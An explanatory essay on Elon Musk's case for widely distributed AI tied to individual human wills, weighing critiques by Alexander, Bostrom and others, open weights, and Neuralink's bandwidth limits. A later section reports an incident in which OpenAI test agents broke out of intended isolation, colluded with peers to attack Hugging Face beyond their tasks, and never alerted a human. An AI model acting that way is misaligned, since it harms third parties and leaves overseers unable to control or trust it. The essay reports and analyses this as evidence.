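# Elon Musk's Vision of Widely Distributed AI Bound to Each Person's Will

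## What Musk proposed and where he said it

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, argued between 2015 and 2017 that advanced artificial intelligence would be safer in many hands than in few. He wanted many people to have AI of similar power and no one to have AI far more powerful than the rest, an arrangement that can be called distributed AI. His condition was that each AI should act as an extension of one person's will. He reasoned that if someone then used an AI to do harm, everyone else could overcome that person with AIs about as strong. He thought a brain implant would eventually connect each person to their AI. To help spread the technology, he co-founded OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit research laboratory.

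The argument reached the public through a founding statement that two of Musk's colleagues signed, two interviews, a conference appearance and a panel discussion. These sources overlap but don't quite match, and it is easy to attribute a phrase to the wrong one. Keeping them separate matters because the tie between an AI and a person meant something different in 2017 than it had in 2015.

### Two dangers

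Musk feared that one company or one ruler would own the strongest AI, and by his own account that fear led to OpenAI. In remarks reported by Fortune (2023), he called himself the "prime mover" behind the laboratory and traced it to talks with Google cofounder Larry Page, at whose house he used to stay. Musk said Page had no interest in AI safety then and once called him a "speciesist" for being pro-human. Google, meanwhile, had bought DeepMind, Demis Hassabis's AI laboratory. Musk gave this account some eight years after OpenAI began, when his friendship with Page had ended, and Page might tell it differently. Still, Musk's remarks from 2016 are consistent with his later account.

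He also feared AI that nobody properly controls. Fortune (2016) reported that, in a Werner Herzog documentary, Musk imagined a hedge fund that tells its AI only to maximise the value of a portfolio. The AI might decide that the best way is to bet against consumer stocks, buy defence stocks "and start a war". In this example, the owner means no harm but gives the AI a badly chosen goal, which it then pursues.

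The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides these difficulties into the control problem, which is how to build AI that does what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to ensure that whoever AI empowers uses it for the common good. The hedge fund's war is an example of the control problem, and a dictator with a perfectly obedient AI is an example of the political problem. Solving one doesn't necessarily solve the other, and much of the dispute over Musk's proposal is about which of them it solves.

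The founders seem to have started from the political side. Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes a published account of a dinner at which they asked whether it would be safer to have a few AI systems controlled by big corporations or a large number of independent ones. They chose the large number because competing systems would check and balance one another. Just as people work together to stop evil actors, they reasoned, independent bots would work together to stop bad bots. According to that account, this was why Musk wanted OpenAI to be truly open, with source code that lots of people could build on. Human will plays little part in the argument at this stage. It relies on bots to restrain other bots, and the analogy doesn't explain why they would side with people.

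### The founding statement and a missing word

OpenAI announced its founding in a statement on 11 December 2015. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director, signed the statement on behalf of the team. It lists Musk and Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, as co-chairs. Musk, Altman and seven other donors had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years.

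OpenAI wrote in its launch statement that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and should spread widely, "in the spirit of liberty". The wording about distribution exists in two versions. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted the statement on the day of the launch for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. In that copy, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* quoted the same words from OpenAI's website on 12 December. The page that OpenAI (2015) had online in June 2026, still under the original date, omits "safely" and reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

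OpenAI probably made the edit within a week of the launch. On 17 December 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) quoted the shorter form of the sentence in *Should AI Be Open?* He could have trimmed it himself, since he joined two distant phrases with an ellipsis. But cutting the last word from the early text would have left "as is possible", and he has "as possible", which matches the later page. It is certain only that OpenAI made the edit between 12 December 2015 and June 2026.

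Without the word "safely", the sentence calls for AI to spread as far as people can manage, rather than only as far as is safe. OpenAI may have just wanted a smoother sentence, since "as is possible safely" is clumsy, but someone who reads only the current page will think the founders were more careless about distribution than their original text shows.

Even the shorter version promises much less than giving everything away. OpenAI would share its patents, if it had any, and would "strongly" encourage researchers to publish papers and code, but not require them to. The authors also thought it important that, when human-level AI came within reach, there should be "a leading research institution" able to put a good outcome for all above its own interest, and they hoped OpenAI would become one. Having an institution in the lead fits poorly with AI that everyone holds in equal measure. The authors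 didn't explain how wide distribution would make anyone safer, but the interviews do include an explanation.

### The interviews and the panel

Musk and Altman gave a first explanation that same month to the journalist Steven Levy. In the passages that Alexander reprinted, Musk described two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number, and sided with the first: "We think probably many is good." He added that, to the degree that one could tie AI to "an extension of individual human will", that was good too. Musk thus used the founding statement's phrase himself. At this stage he hedged both ideas and did not claim that they depended on each other. When Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering a "Dr. Evil", Musk called it an excellent question that the founders had debated "quite a bit", and Altman replied that many AIs would help to stop the occasional bad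 actor. Musk did tell Levy, in a line that Greenspun quotes, that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

Six months later Musk gave Altman's answer himself at the Code Conference, an event run by the technology news site Recode in Rancho Palos Verdes, California. He spoke for more than an hour on 1 June 2016, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk shares views on tech, cars, and life during Code Conference*. His remarks are the clearest short version of the whole argument, but also the one with the least reliable wording. If the anonymous Musk Wiki's *Code Conference (2016)* is right, Recode published the video without a transcript, so the quotations in circulation come from reporters.

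A PCMag reporter wrote down the central lines in an article that also ran on Fox Business as *Musk Issues Warning About 'Super AI'*. Musk wanted a world without "one entity that has some super AI" a million times smarter than anything else. If that power were spread broadly, he said, "we can link AI power to everyone's will". Each person would own an AI agent, and if someone turned out to be dangerous, "the collective will of others can overcome that bad actor". This argument combines the two ideas from December, because the collective will can overcome a bad actor only if people have AIs of similar strength and those AIs follow their owners' wills. But the reporter's ellipsis and bracketed "[and]" show that the quotation joins separate stretches of speech, and "that bad actor" must refer to someone Musk mentioned in a part of the talk that the article omits.

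Outlets also differ on smaller points. PCMag quotes Musk as warning against AI "concentrated in the power of a few", while SiliconANGLE quotes him in its title, *The power of AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of a few"* (2016). SiliconANGLE's wording is more likely, since Musk used "in the hands of a few" again in his Y Combinator interview, though only the recording can confirm it. Both outlets quote him as saying "there is only one" when asked who worried him, but PCMag reports the question as who might be pursuing an evil super AI, and SiliconANGLE as which technology company concerned him. Musk refused to say whom he meant, though Google is the obvious guess, given what he later said about Page.

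Accounts of Musk's remarks differed on which danger he had in mind. SiliconANGLE reported that he worried less about AI becoming a threat by itself than about a very small number of companies owning the most powerful systems. Hagemann (2016), in *The Decentralization, Distribution, and Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, interpreted him as fearing both "a capricious AI" and a superintelligence in the hands of a small, self-serving group. Hagemann's reading is better supported, because Musk had also said on stage that any digital superintelligence that "exceeds us all by a lot" had better be benign. That is a worry about the AI itself, and distributing agents widely does not obviously address it.

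*Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), Altman's interview with Musk for Y Combinator, discusses both dangers in more detail. Y Combinator posted the transcript on 15 September 2016, but the interview may have been recorded earlier. In it, Altman calls OpenAI a "six-month-old company". If he meant that exactly, the recording dates from around June, close to the Code Conference.

On this occasion, Musk did not think the risk was that AI would develop a will of its own "right off the bat" (the transcript has "all of its own", presumably a mishearing). He was more concerned that "someone may use it in a way that is bad". He also raised the possibility of theft, which he had not done on the earlier occasions. Even if the owner of a uniquely powerful AI meant well, an "evil dictator" could steal it, or a country could send its intelligence agency to take it.

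Musk then claimed to have an answer to the control problem too. He said wide distribution had to be combined with a fast link between the computer and the cortex, the thinking part of the brain. If people merged with AI in this way, and anyone who wanted the link could have it, "then we solve the control problem as well". He said nobody would need to fear a dictator AI "because we are the AI, collectively".

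Musk had opened this answer by telling Altman that his picture of the future was "not prescriptive" but "simply hopefully predictive". He said he was not advocating it, and that it was probably "the best of the available alternatives" he could come up with, though maybe somebody else could find a better one. Yet within a minute or so he was saying that "we must have democratization of AI technology" and that he and Altman had created OpenAI for that reason, which goes beyond prediction. He probably meant that he ranked this future above the others without much liking it. If so, finding a flaw in the proposal is not enough to refute him; a critic also needs a better alternative.

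The panel came last, at Beneficial AI 2017, a conference that the Future of Life Institute held at Asilomar, California. The schedule in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Musk's session on the afternoon of Saturday 7 January, with Bostrom and Hassabis among the other panellists. The discussion is sometimes given a later date because Sam Harris, who was also on the panel, posted it on his own site as *Superintelligence* (2017) on 30 January.

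According to Big Think, which timestamps each remark, Musk considered powerful AI inevitable and wanted government regulation, as well as wide distribution, to reduce its dangers. He said a good future needs a direct neural interface that everybody has, because a smaller group with such powers would become "dictators" with "dominion over Earth". He said AI would then be "tied to our consciousness, tied to our will" and to "the sum of individual human will", and society would probably be more equal than it is today.

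People readily confuse Musk's Asilomar remark with what he said at the Code Conference in June 2016, where he also spoke of linking AI power to everyone's will. At the Code Conference the link was an agent, a piece of software that works for its owner, while at Asilomar it was a connection to the brain. In the Code Conference remark, the "collective will of others" defeats a particular wrongdoer, whereas the Asilomar remark mentions no wrongdoer and has the "sum of individual human will" steering AI as a whole.

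### The argument in steps

Put together from all five occasions, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI will become far more powerful than it is now, and nobody is going to prevent that. (Common ground for both dangers.)
2. A company, ruler or small group that alone holds AI far beyond the rest can dominate everyone else. (Misuse by people.)
3. Good intentions in the owner do not remove this danger, because somebody worse can steal the AI. (Misuse by people.)
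4. If many people hold AI of similar power, and each AI acts on its owner's wishes, the others can together overcome one who uses it to do harm. (Misuse by people.)
5. If AI works as part of each person's own mind, and anyone who wants it can have it, no separate AI is left to seize control. (AI that escapes control.)
6. Musk knows of no better arrangement. (Both dangers.)

Conclusion: the best available course is to spread AI widely and to tie each AI to one person's will.

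The political half of the argument depends on premise 4, the claim of collective restraint. This premise requires some assumptions that Musk did not spell out. Most owners must wish no harm, as Altman did say to Levy ("most humans are good"), and they must be willing and able to act together in time. The premise also assumes that an AI obeys its owner. Within a week of OpenAI's launch, Alexander objected that all the talk of who would use AI presupposes "that you can use an AI", which the control problem puts in doubt.

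Premise 5 would answer the objection if it were true. Musk stated it only in the 2016 interview and on the 2017 panel, and it depends on a brain link far faster than any that existed then. Until someone builds one, premise 4 must be carried out with ordinary software agents, and ensuring that those agents do what their owners intend is still the control problem.

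## Whether many AIs would restrain one bad actor

Altman made the fullest early case that many AIs would restrain one bad actor when he answered Levy's question about Dr. Evil. In the exchange, which Alexander reprinted, Altman said that in ordinary life "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad elements", and he expected many AIs to do the same. He worried about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because there would be "nothing to counteract it" if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

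This argument is attractive because nobody has to pick a trustworthy owner. A single failure by the owner of one dominant AI could be permanent, but if many people hold AIs, the others can still respond.

Besides mostly decent holders and AIs that obey them, the claim requires the holders' AIs to be of comparable power, or the strongest could beat the rest. It also requires defence to keep pace with attack, since even a big majority can't contain someone whose weapon works before they can react. Altman's terms make comparable power somewhat less likely. He told Levy that OpenAI would make its work available to everyone, but that people who repurposed it wouldn't have to share the result, so a Dr. Evil could add private improvements to what everyone else had.

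### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander thought a careless developer was a greater danger than Dr. Evil, the villain Altman had in mind. If Dr. Evil managed to use a superintelligent AI, he wrote, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because he had little hope that anybody would control the first one. He imagined a race between two other characters. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral would win if the two were evenly matched. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give her a lead. Open publication would remove that advantage, because Dr. Amoral could download the principles she had worked out and switch on an AI while she was still testing.

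This matters most if there is a hard takeoff, a very fast jump from weak AI to AI far beyond human ability. Alexander's example was an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. He argued from evolution that such a jump is possible. It took about twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. Perhaps the hard engineering lies well below the human level, and progress after that mostly requires adding more simulated neurons. In that case, AIs would not stay comparable in power for long enough to matter, because the first to take off would be too far ahead to restrain before anyone else's could respond.

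A fast jump also makes the control problem harder. Google Maps sometimes tells people to drive off cliffs, and Google patches it. An AI more powerful than its makers might resist the patch, so they would have to find the fault while the AI was still weak and trust that their fix held as it grew. Open release takes away the time they need to do this.

Alexander doubted that the benefit of openness was worth the risk. He argued that a government would notice a private group with a quarter of its power and act against it. Someone using AI could defeat the government only by gaining power too fast for it to respond. That would require a hard takeoff, in which case, he argued, nobody should share AI research openly. This is a good reply to fears about a company, but a weaker one to Musk's fear of a dictator, because in that case the government is the danger. The essay's concern had some influence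 inside OpenAI. Within weeks, Sutskever emailed Musk that the laboratory should share less as it came closer to building AI.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard gave the most direct answer to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He argued that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions have. The winner of the race would already be using those resources fairly efficiently, which leaves little room for a sudden leap. An AI also needs knowledge, and it gains much of that by interacting with the world, which takes time. A project on this scale would be hard to hide, so governments could find it and stop it if the public demanded it.

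But Hibbard's reply only partly supports Musk. He expected the same costs to keep the number of advanced AIs small, and the early ones to extend their lead because their intelligence would earn money that could buy more intelligence. He foresaw "a world shaped by a few large AIs", with an alert public and open source code as checks on their owners. If Hibbard was right, a careless person who downloads an AI is much less dangerous than Alexander feared, but other ordinary users are also much less able to restrain a large AI.

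### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published a few months after OpenAI's launch, Bostrom (2016) quoted Musk's line about empowering as many people as possible and partly agreed with it. He argued that openness narrows the gaps between developers, making it less likely that one of them becomes powerful enough to monopolise the benefits of AI.

Giving everybody the same algorithms doesn't give them equal AI, because they still differ in data and computing power, and computing power largely follows existing wealth and political power. Bostrom also described a case in which openness helps a small group to win. Suppose that building advanced AI takes several key ideas and that each researcher has the same small chance of finding each one. A large closed laboratory then has an enormous advantage, because its advantage multiplies with every idea it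 must find. In his simple model, if a lone researcher has probability *p* of finding any given idea in the time available and a group has probability *q*, the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to find all *k* ideas. If the lone researcher has about a 10% chance per idea, a group of ten is roughly 290 times as likely to find three ideas, but only about seven times as likely to succeed if two of the three are already public. So when computers are already powerful enough and only the last idea is missing, openness improves the odds of a lone researcher, who could then capture everything.

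Bostrom's main objection was that a close race makes it harder for developers to stop and make their AI safe. Suppose the controls for an AI take six months to build and can be built only once the AI is otherwise finished. A developer with a two-year lead can stop for six months and still be ahead. In a close race, a developer who stops loses the lead to somebody less careful, and the larger the field, the more likely it is to contain somebody who will go ahead without safeguards. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a critical essay, argued similarly that DeepMind had once had a comfortable lead and that OpenAI's arrival gave it a reason to hurry. The objection matters less if developers can work out the controls in advance, but nobody could promise that in 2016.

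Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check on our behalf. Competition among many modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species. AIs built from one template might all have the same flaw, and openness makes shared templates more likely because laboratories can reuse one another's code. Different AIs might also interact in ways nobody planned, as simple trading programs did in the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010. A balance of power could also hold for a while and then break when one side made a breakthrough. Bostrom could imagine AIs competing for human customers as companies do, but he thought this depended on a state strong enough to enforce the law on them. Altman's comparison with ordinary society depends on the same thing, since good people there mostly contain bad ones through police and courts.

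Bostrom's last objection concerns the offence-defence balance, or whether a technology makes it easier to cause harm or to prevent it. Suppose it becomes cheap to engineer a microbe that wrecks the natural environment, but protecting against it remains ruinously expensive. With many independent actors, somebody eventually releases the microbe, whether by accident, for blackmail or out of conviction, and it doesn't help much that nearly everyone else is decent. Bostrom called his analysis tentative, but he judged that for someone trying to minimise the risk of human extinction, the closer competition that openness brings was probably harmful overall.

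### How many attempts defenders can let through

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this last objection depends on scale. Suppose one AI holder in a million attempts a catastrophe each year, and holders decide independently. With a million holders, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With a billion holders, there are about 1,000 attempts a year, or 100,000 in a century. Defenders must stop 99.999% of them to allow only one success a century.

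Leaving AI with a single holder is also risky. If that holder has a 1% chance each year of turning tyrant, the chance of it happening within a century is also about 63%. If *N* people hold AI, each attempts a catastrophe with yearly probability *p*, and defenders stop a share *s* of attempts, the expected number of successful attempts a year is *Np*(1 − *s*). Distribution is safer when that number is below the sole holder's yearly chance of turning tyrant.

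| Sole holder's yearly chance of turning tyrant | Share defenders must stop, one million holders | Share defenders must stop, one billion holders |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 99% | 99.999% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

The comparison treats a tyranny and a catastrophe as equally bad, though they may not be. A tyranny backed by AI could last forever, while many attacks would do limited damage. The comparison also leaves out that a billion holders of AI would include many more defenders. In effect, Musk claims that the share of attacks they stop rises fast enough to make up for the extra attempts. That seems plausible for somebody who wants to rule, because a would-be ruler has to keep beating everyone else, which gives them time to join forces. It is much less plausible for somebody who only wants to destroy and needs to succeed once.

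### Open weights in 2026

The argument has since moved from source code to open weights, a trained model's numerical parameters published so that anyone can download, run and retrain it. In July 2026 Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. The following month Alexander revised his position in *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

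Alexander explained that he and other early critics had not known how much computing power and training would matter. They had pictured AI as algorithms that could leak and turn anyone who had them into a leading laboratory. But somebody who downloads a model can use it without being able to improve it beyond the best models, so Dr. Amoral would have the plans but not the supercomputer he needs. Hibbard had already said much the same in 2016, but Alexander's change of mind still removes a good part of the original case against openness.

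Alexander also took comfort from the fact that the best closed models had been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years, a lead he expected to continue. If the closed models are safe and an open one turns out to be dangerous, the closed ones will have six months to warn people and prepare. He didn't assume the closed models would be safe, since he thinks nobody yet knows how to align AI. His reassurance also depends on unequal power, which is a further difficulty for Musk's argument. The restraint comes from a handful of companies with stronger models, and it would disappear if everyone caught up.

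Misuse remains the larger worry. A developer can train a model not to hack, but anyone who has the weights can train it to hack again. Alexander expects criminals to do this and governments to respond with a ban after the first serious harm. He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. He argues that AI will make them twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack should come first and serve as a warning. He admits that this warning might not come in time, because such attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly.

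Alexander nevertheless declined to campaign for a ban, partly because he thinks the other side has a point. Open weights are the only way a person can truly own an AI, whereas a company's customers use its AI on the company's terms and can lose access. He compared owners to free yeomen and customers to corporate serfs. Supporters add that criminals will get capable models anyway, so honest people should have them for defence. Alexander would be surprised if this defence worked, but he thinks people should get the chance to try it.

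Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, proposed judging separately whether to release each kind of information. Papers and data are useful to other researchers and hard to turn into a working system, while a complete, runnable human-level AI would be extremely unsafe to release before thorough testing. A developer might publish the code that defines an AI's objective and withhold the code that pursues it. Releasing a model's weights is at the risky end of her scale because it gives out the working system.

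### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case is relevant to whether AIs would restrain one another because it involved many agents of similar ability, each with its own task, and some began to do something that others recognised as wrong.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for some hours beforehand, over 90% joined quickly.

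Few agents objected. The investigators describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and another that carried on but refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. One agent asked the others whether it could email an outside researcher, and dropped the idea after a second agent vetoed it as manipulative. So agents could restrain one another on a detail, but neither of these two stopped the attack. A search of some 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did so.

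The presence of other agents seems to have made things worse. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Cotra's personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), stressed how willing the agents were to help their "peers", even when that meant failing their own tasks. The other agents had no part in ending the attack, which wound down after many runs ended at once, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face then locked out the remaining agents.

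This is only a partial test of Musk's idea. Greenblatt reported that the main model involved was a single internal OpenAI model, and that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Most of the agents were therefore copies with the same training and tendencies. All the agents were trying to beat the same scoring system, and none had an owner who stood to lose from the break-in. In Musk's world, the agents would belong to people with opposing interests, and Hugging Face's own agents would be on the other side. The figures also leave out the many thousands of agents in the same tests that never found the others and so had no chance to object.

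Still, the incident fits Bostrom's warning about shared flaws well. If millions of people run personal agents built on three or four models, those agents may provide closer to three or four independent checks than millions. A fairer test would have agents from different developers, working for owners with different interests, watch one another. The Hugging Face case gives no reason to expect that such agents would fail, but it counts against the founders' early hope that good bots would band together against bad ones simply because there were many of them.

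### Defenders first

Project Glasswing is better evidence about whether defence can keep pace. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to roughly 50 organisations that maintain important software before releasing anything similar to the public. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

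Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Here Musk's idea worked roughly as he hoped, with many people using AI to protect what they run.

Repairs went more slowly. Of 530 serious bugs that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers of open-source projects, 75 had a patch. It was early, and Anthropic expected many more patches, but some maintainers had asked it to report bugs more slowly because they couldn't keep up. An attacker only needs to find one flaw and exploit it, while a defender has to find the flaw, confirm it, write a patch and get users to install it, and much of that still depends on people's time. Giving both sides the same AI therefore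 doesn't make them equal, at least at first. Repairs were faster where organisations could fix their own code. Anthropic's customers used a weaker, publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project. A week later the company launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model ("Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5", June 2026). The launch ended the defenders' head start of about two months. They had it because one company was ahead and chose to wait, an option that Bostrom expected a close race to remove.

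## Tying an AI to one person, by software agent and by brain implant

For many AIs to hold one wrongdoer in check, each has to do what its owner wants. Musk had in mind two ways to tie an AI to a person. One is a software agent that serves its user, much as a phone app does. The other is a brain-computer interface, a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. He tended to present the interface as a faster version of the agent, but he also made a much bigger claim, that it would solve the control problem.

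### Cyborgs and house cats

Musk described the software version first, in the 2015 interview with Levy, which the electronics magazine Elektor quotes. He hoped that each person would be "essentially symbiotic with AI", with no large central intelligence that felt like "an other". He said email, social media and phone apps already make people superhuman in this way, without anyone thinking of them as separate beings.

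Musk repeated the idea at the Code Conference. According to The Journal's *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us to the role of a 'house cat'*, he said that "we're already a cyborg" because everyone has a partial digital version of themselves online. He thought a phone gave its owner more power than the US president had 20 years earlier.

The comparison fairly describes how people feel about their phones. It is less useful for understanding control, because an email program does nothing until somebody uses it, while an AI agent can work for hours without instructions, and its user may not understand everything it does.

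In the same talk, Musk said that AI would leave people far behind. Even if all went well, "we would be a pet basically", like a house cat. Fortune's *Tech CEOs Declare This the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported that his remedy was a "neural lace", an implant that would let people keep up. He therefore wanted a brain link both to keep AI under control and to keep people from becoming irrelevant.

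Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build the link, the journalist Ashlee Vance writes in *The Merge*. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2019 episode *Elon Musk*, Musk said that Neuralink would first treat injuries and diseases of the brain and spinal cord, and that these treatments would be "steps to address the existential risk associated with digital superintelligence". He wanted a working interface before superintelligence arrived, or at least soon after.

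### Would merging solve the control problem?

In the Altman interview, Musk described the brain as a limbic system, which supplies instincts, and a cortex, which does the thinking. He said the two work well together and that he had never met anyone who wanted to be rid of either. People also have a third layer, made up of their email, phones and applications, which he later called the "digital tertiary layer". Bandwidth, the amount of information passed each second, is high between the limbic system and the cortex but low between the cortex and the digital layer, because people reach that layer only through their fingers and speech. Musk argued that a fast link would join all three into an "AI human symbiote", leaving the merged person with no separate AI to fear.

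The argument for a brain implant is weak where it assumes that a fast link would merge the person with the AI. With more bandwidth, a person could tell the AI more and learn more about what it was doing. That would help with misunderstandings, but it wouldn't give the AI any reason to obey.

Musk expects an AI to obey its person because, he argues, a less intelligent system already directs a more intelligent one in the human brain. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people have "a monkey brain with a computer stuck on it" and that "the dumb thing controls the smart thing."

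But the limbic system and the cortex evolved together in one body and can't be separated, whereas a company trains an AI separately, and the AI can run without any particular brain. Musk's own example is also awkward for him. He said that people have put a "truly stupendous amount of thinking" into sex without procreation, because it makes the limbic system happy. The cortex satisfies the impulse while defeating the purpose for which the impulse evolved. An AI that served the cortex in the same way might make people feel they were getting what they want without actually giving it to them.

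Musk also expected the vast majority of a merged person's intelligence to be digital. He thought the machine would have to do nearly all the adapting, since the brain can't change much. The merged person's behaviour would then depend mostly on the digital part, so somebody would still have to solve the control problem by getting its goals right beforehand. By 2019 Musk sounded much less sure of his solution. He put the chance of a successful merger at "above zero", and joked that it might improve from one in a million to one in ten as Neuralink made progress.

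If merging did give each person full control of an AI, it would give a dictator the same control. "We are the AI, collectively" does not address this problem, since a population of merged people would still have enemies and need to restrain them.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected to this approach in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). If people need brain surgery to survive their own technology, he argued, they have probably made a mistake. He would rather build AI that is uncertain about what people want and therefore defers to them. Musk's answer to this kind of objection was "if you cannot beat them, join them". He didn't think people could stay smarter than a digital supercomputer, so he saw joining it as the remaining option. But Russell's proposal doesn't require people to be smarter than the AI, and if it worked, nobody would need an implant for safety.

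### Ten bits a second

Neuralink's results are impressive as medicine. Its N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on fine threads, which a robot sews into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that plans movement. Software turns the signals for an intended movement into cursor commands. In November 2026 the company reported more than 30 participants and had permission from the US Food and Drug Administration for a pivotal trial, which can support a later application to sell a device. Hollie Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, noted that the implant is still investigational and does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

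The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, reached 9.51 bits a second in 2024 with only about 15% of his electrodes active, according to the fan site ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* A later participant passed 10 bits a second within a week, according to a company update reported in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Ten bits a second is equivalent to picking the right target from 1,024 equally likely ones every second. In a 2017 Stanford study, three people with earlier implants reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits a second.

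Able-bodied people use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits a second, so the implant gives a paralysed person roughly the speed of a mouse user. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* quotes Musk's forecast that Neuralink would beat the record "by orders of magnitude" within years.

Human limits may prevent this. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that people act at about 10 bits a second, although their senses take in about a billion. The lower figure is an average across activities such as typing, speaking, memorising digits and solving Rubik's cubes. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* explains that the higher figure comes from the eye, whose roughly 6 million light-sensitive cones each produce some 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion in total.

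The low figure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. When somebody types, for example, it counts which key they press but not how hard they press it. Meister told Scientific American that Musk would communicate no faster with his brain connected to a computer than by telephone.

Matt Angle puts the limit higher, at 50 bits a second across many tasks, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. His company, Paradromics, makes a rival implant and so has an interest in the answer, but even a fivefold increase would be small compared with Musk's forecast.

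In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), the biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang notes that all these measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies, so they might miss a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. Jiang doubts that it is faster by orders of magnitude, because the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain speed. A skilled cube solver makes only a few choices a second and relies on practised movements for the rest. More electrodes may not help anyone decide faster, but they can still make an implant more accurate, since recovering a slow message from noisy signals takes a lot of recording.

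AI agents have no such limit. Suppose an agent writes 50 words a second and each word carries 5 bits. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) estimates that human speech carries about 13 bits a second at the level of words, which is also about 5 bits a word if people say about two and a half words a second.

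| Source | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| One Neuralink user, moving a cursor | about 10 |
| One person speaking, counted by words | about 13 |
| One agent writing text | 250 |
| A thousand agents writing different texts | 250,000 |

In an hour, the thousand agents would write 180 million words. A person reading four words a second for eight hours a day would need more than four years to read them. Even if this estimate were ten times too high, the job would still be unmanageable.

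But a person can sometimes control an AI without keeping up with it. A taxi passenger can choose one of a million addresses with 20 bits, which takes two seconds at Neuralink's present rate of 10 bits a second, and leave the driving to the driver. That rate is plenty if the driver is competent and honest, and describing the address in more detail won't help if the driver means to go somewhere else. More bandwidth helps when an AI is trying to follow instructions but has misunderstood them, and a quick correction can stop it.

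### Which wishes count

A fast implant would also pick up much that its user never meant to say. Jiang lists fatigue, emotion, shifts of attention and actions that the brain prepares but cancels. A word active in the language system may be only one of several candidates. Jiang argues that such a signal becomes communication only when the person selects, recognises and authorises it.

If an AI built on Musk's plan waits for its user to confirm each wish, the human slows it down again. If it acts on whatever it detects, it may follow an impulse the person would have rejected a moment later. Someone trying to quit smoking, for example, wants a cigarette and also wants not to want one. Musk admitted to Altman that the cortex and the limbic system "may disagree", and Altman replied that it generally works pretty well. But if the monkey brain is in control, as Musk later said, an AI tied to a person's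 will could serve the cravings that the person is trying to resist.

The most useful signals might be those that help an AI notice a mistake. Jiang's list includes error signals, and an agent that detected its user's alarm could pause and ask. That would improve safety, though less than Musk had in mind.

### Who maintains the implant and who gets one

Most of Arbaugh's electrodes stopped giving useful signals after threads pulled back from his brain. The Debrief reported that Neuralink updated the implant's algorithm in response and said this solved the problem. Arbaugh benefited, but such updates also let the company change how a device interprets its owner's brain, and the owner has little choice but to trust the company.

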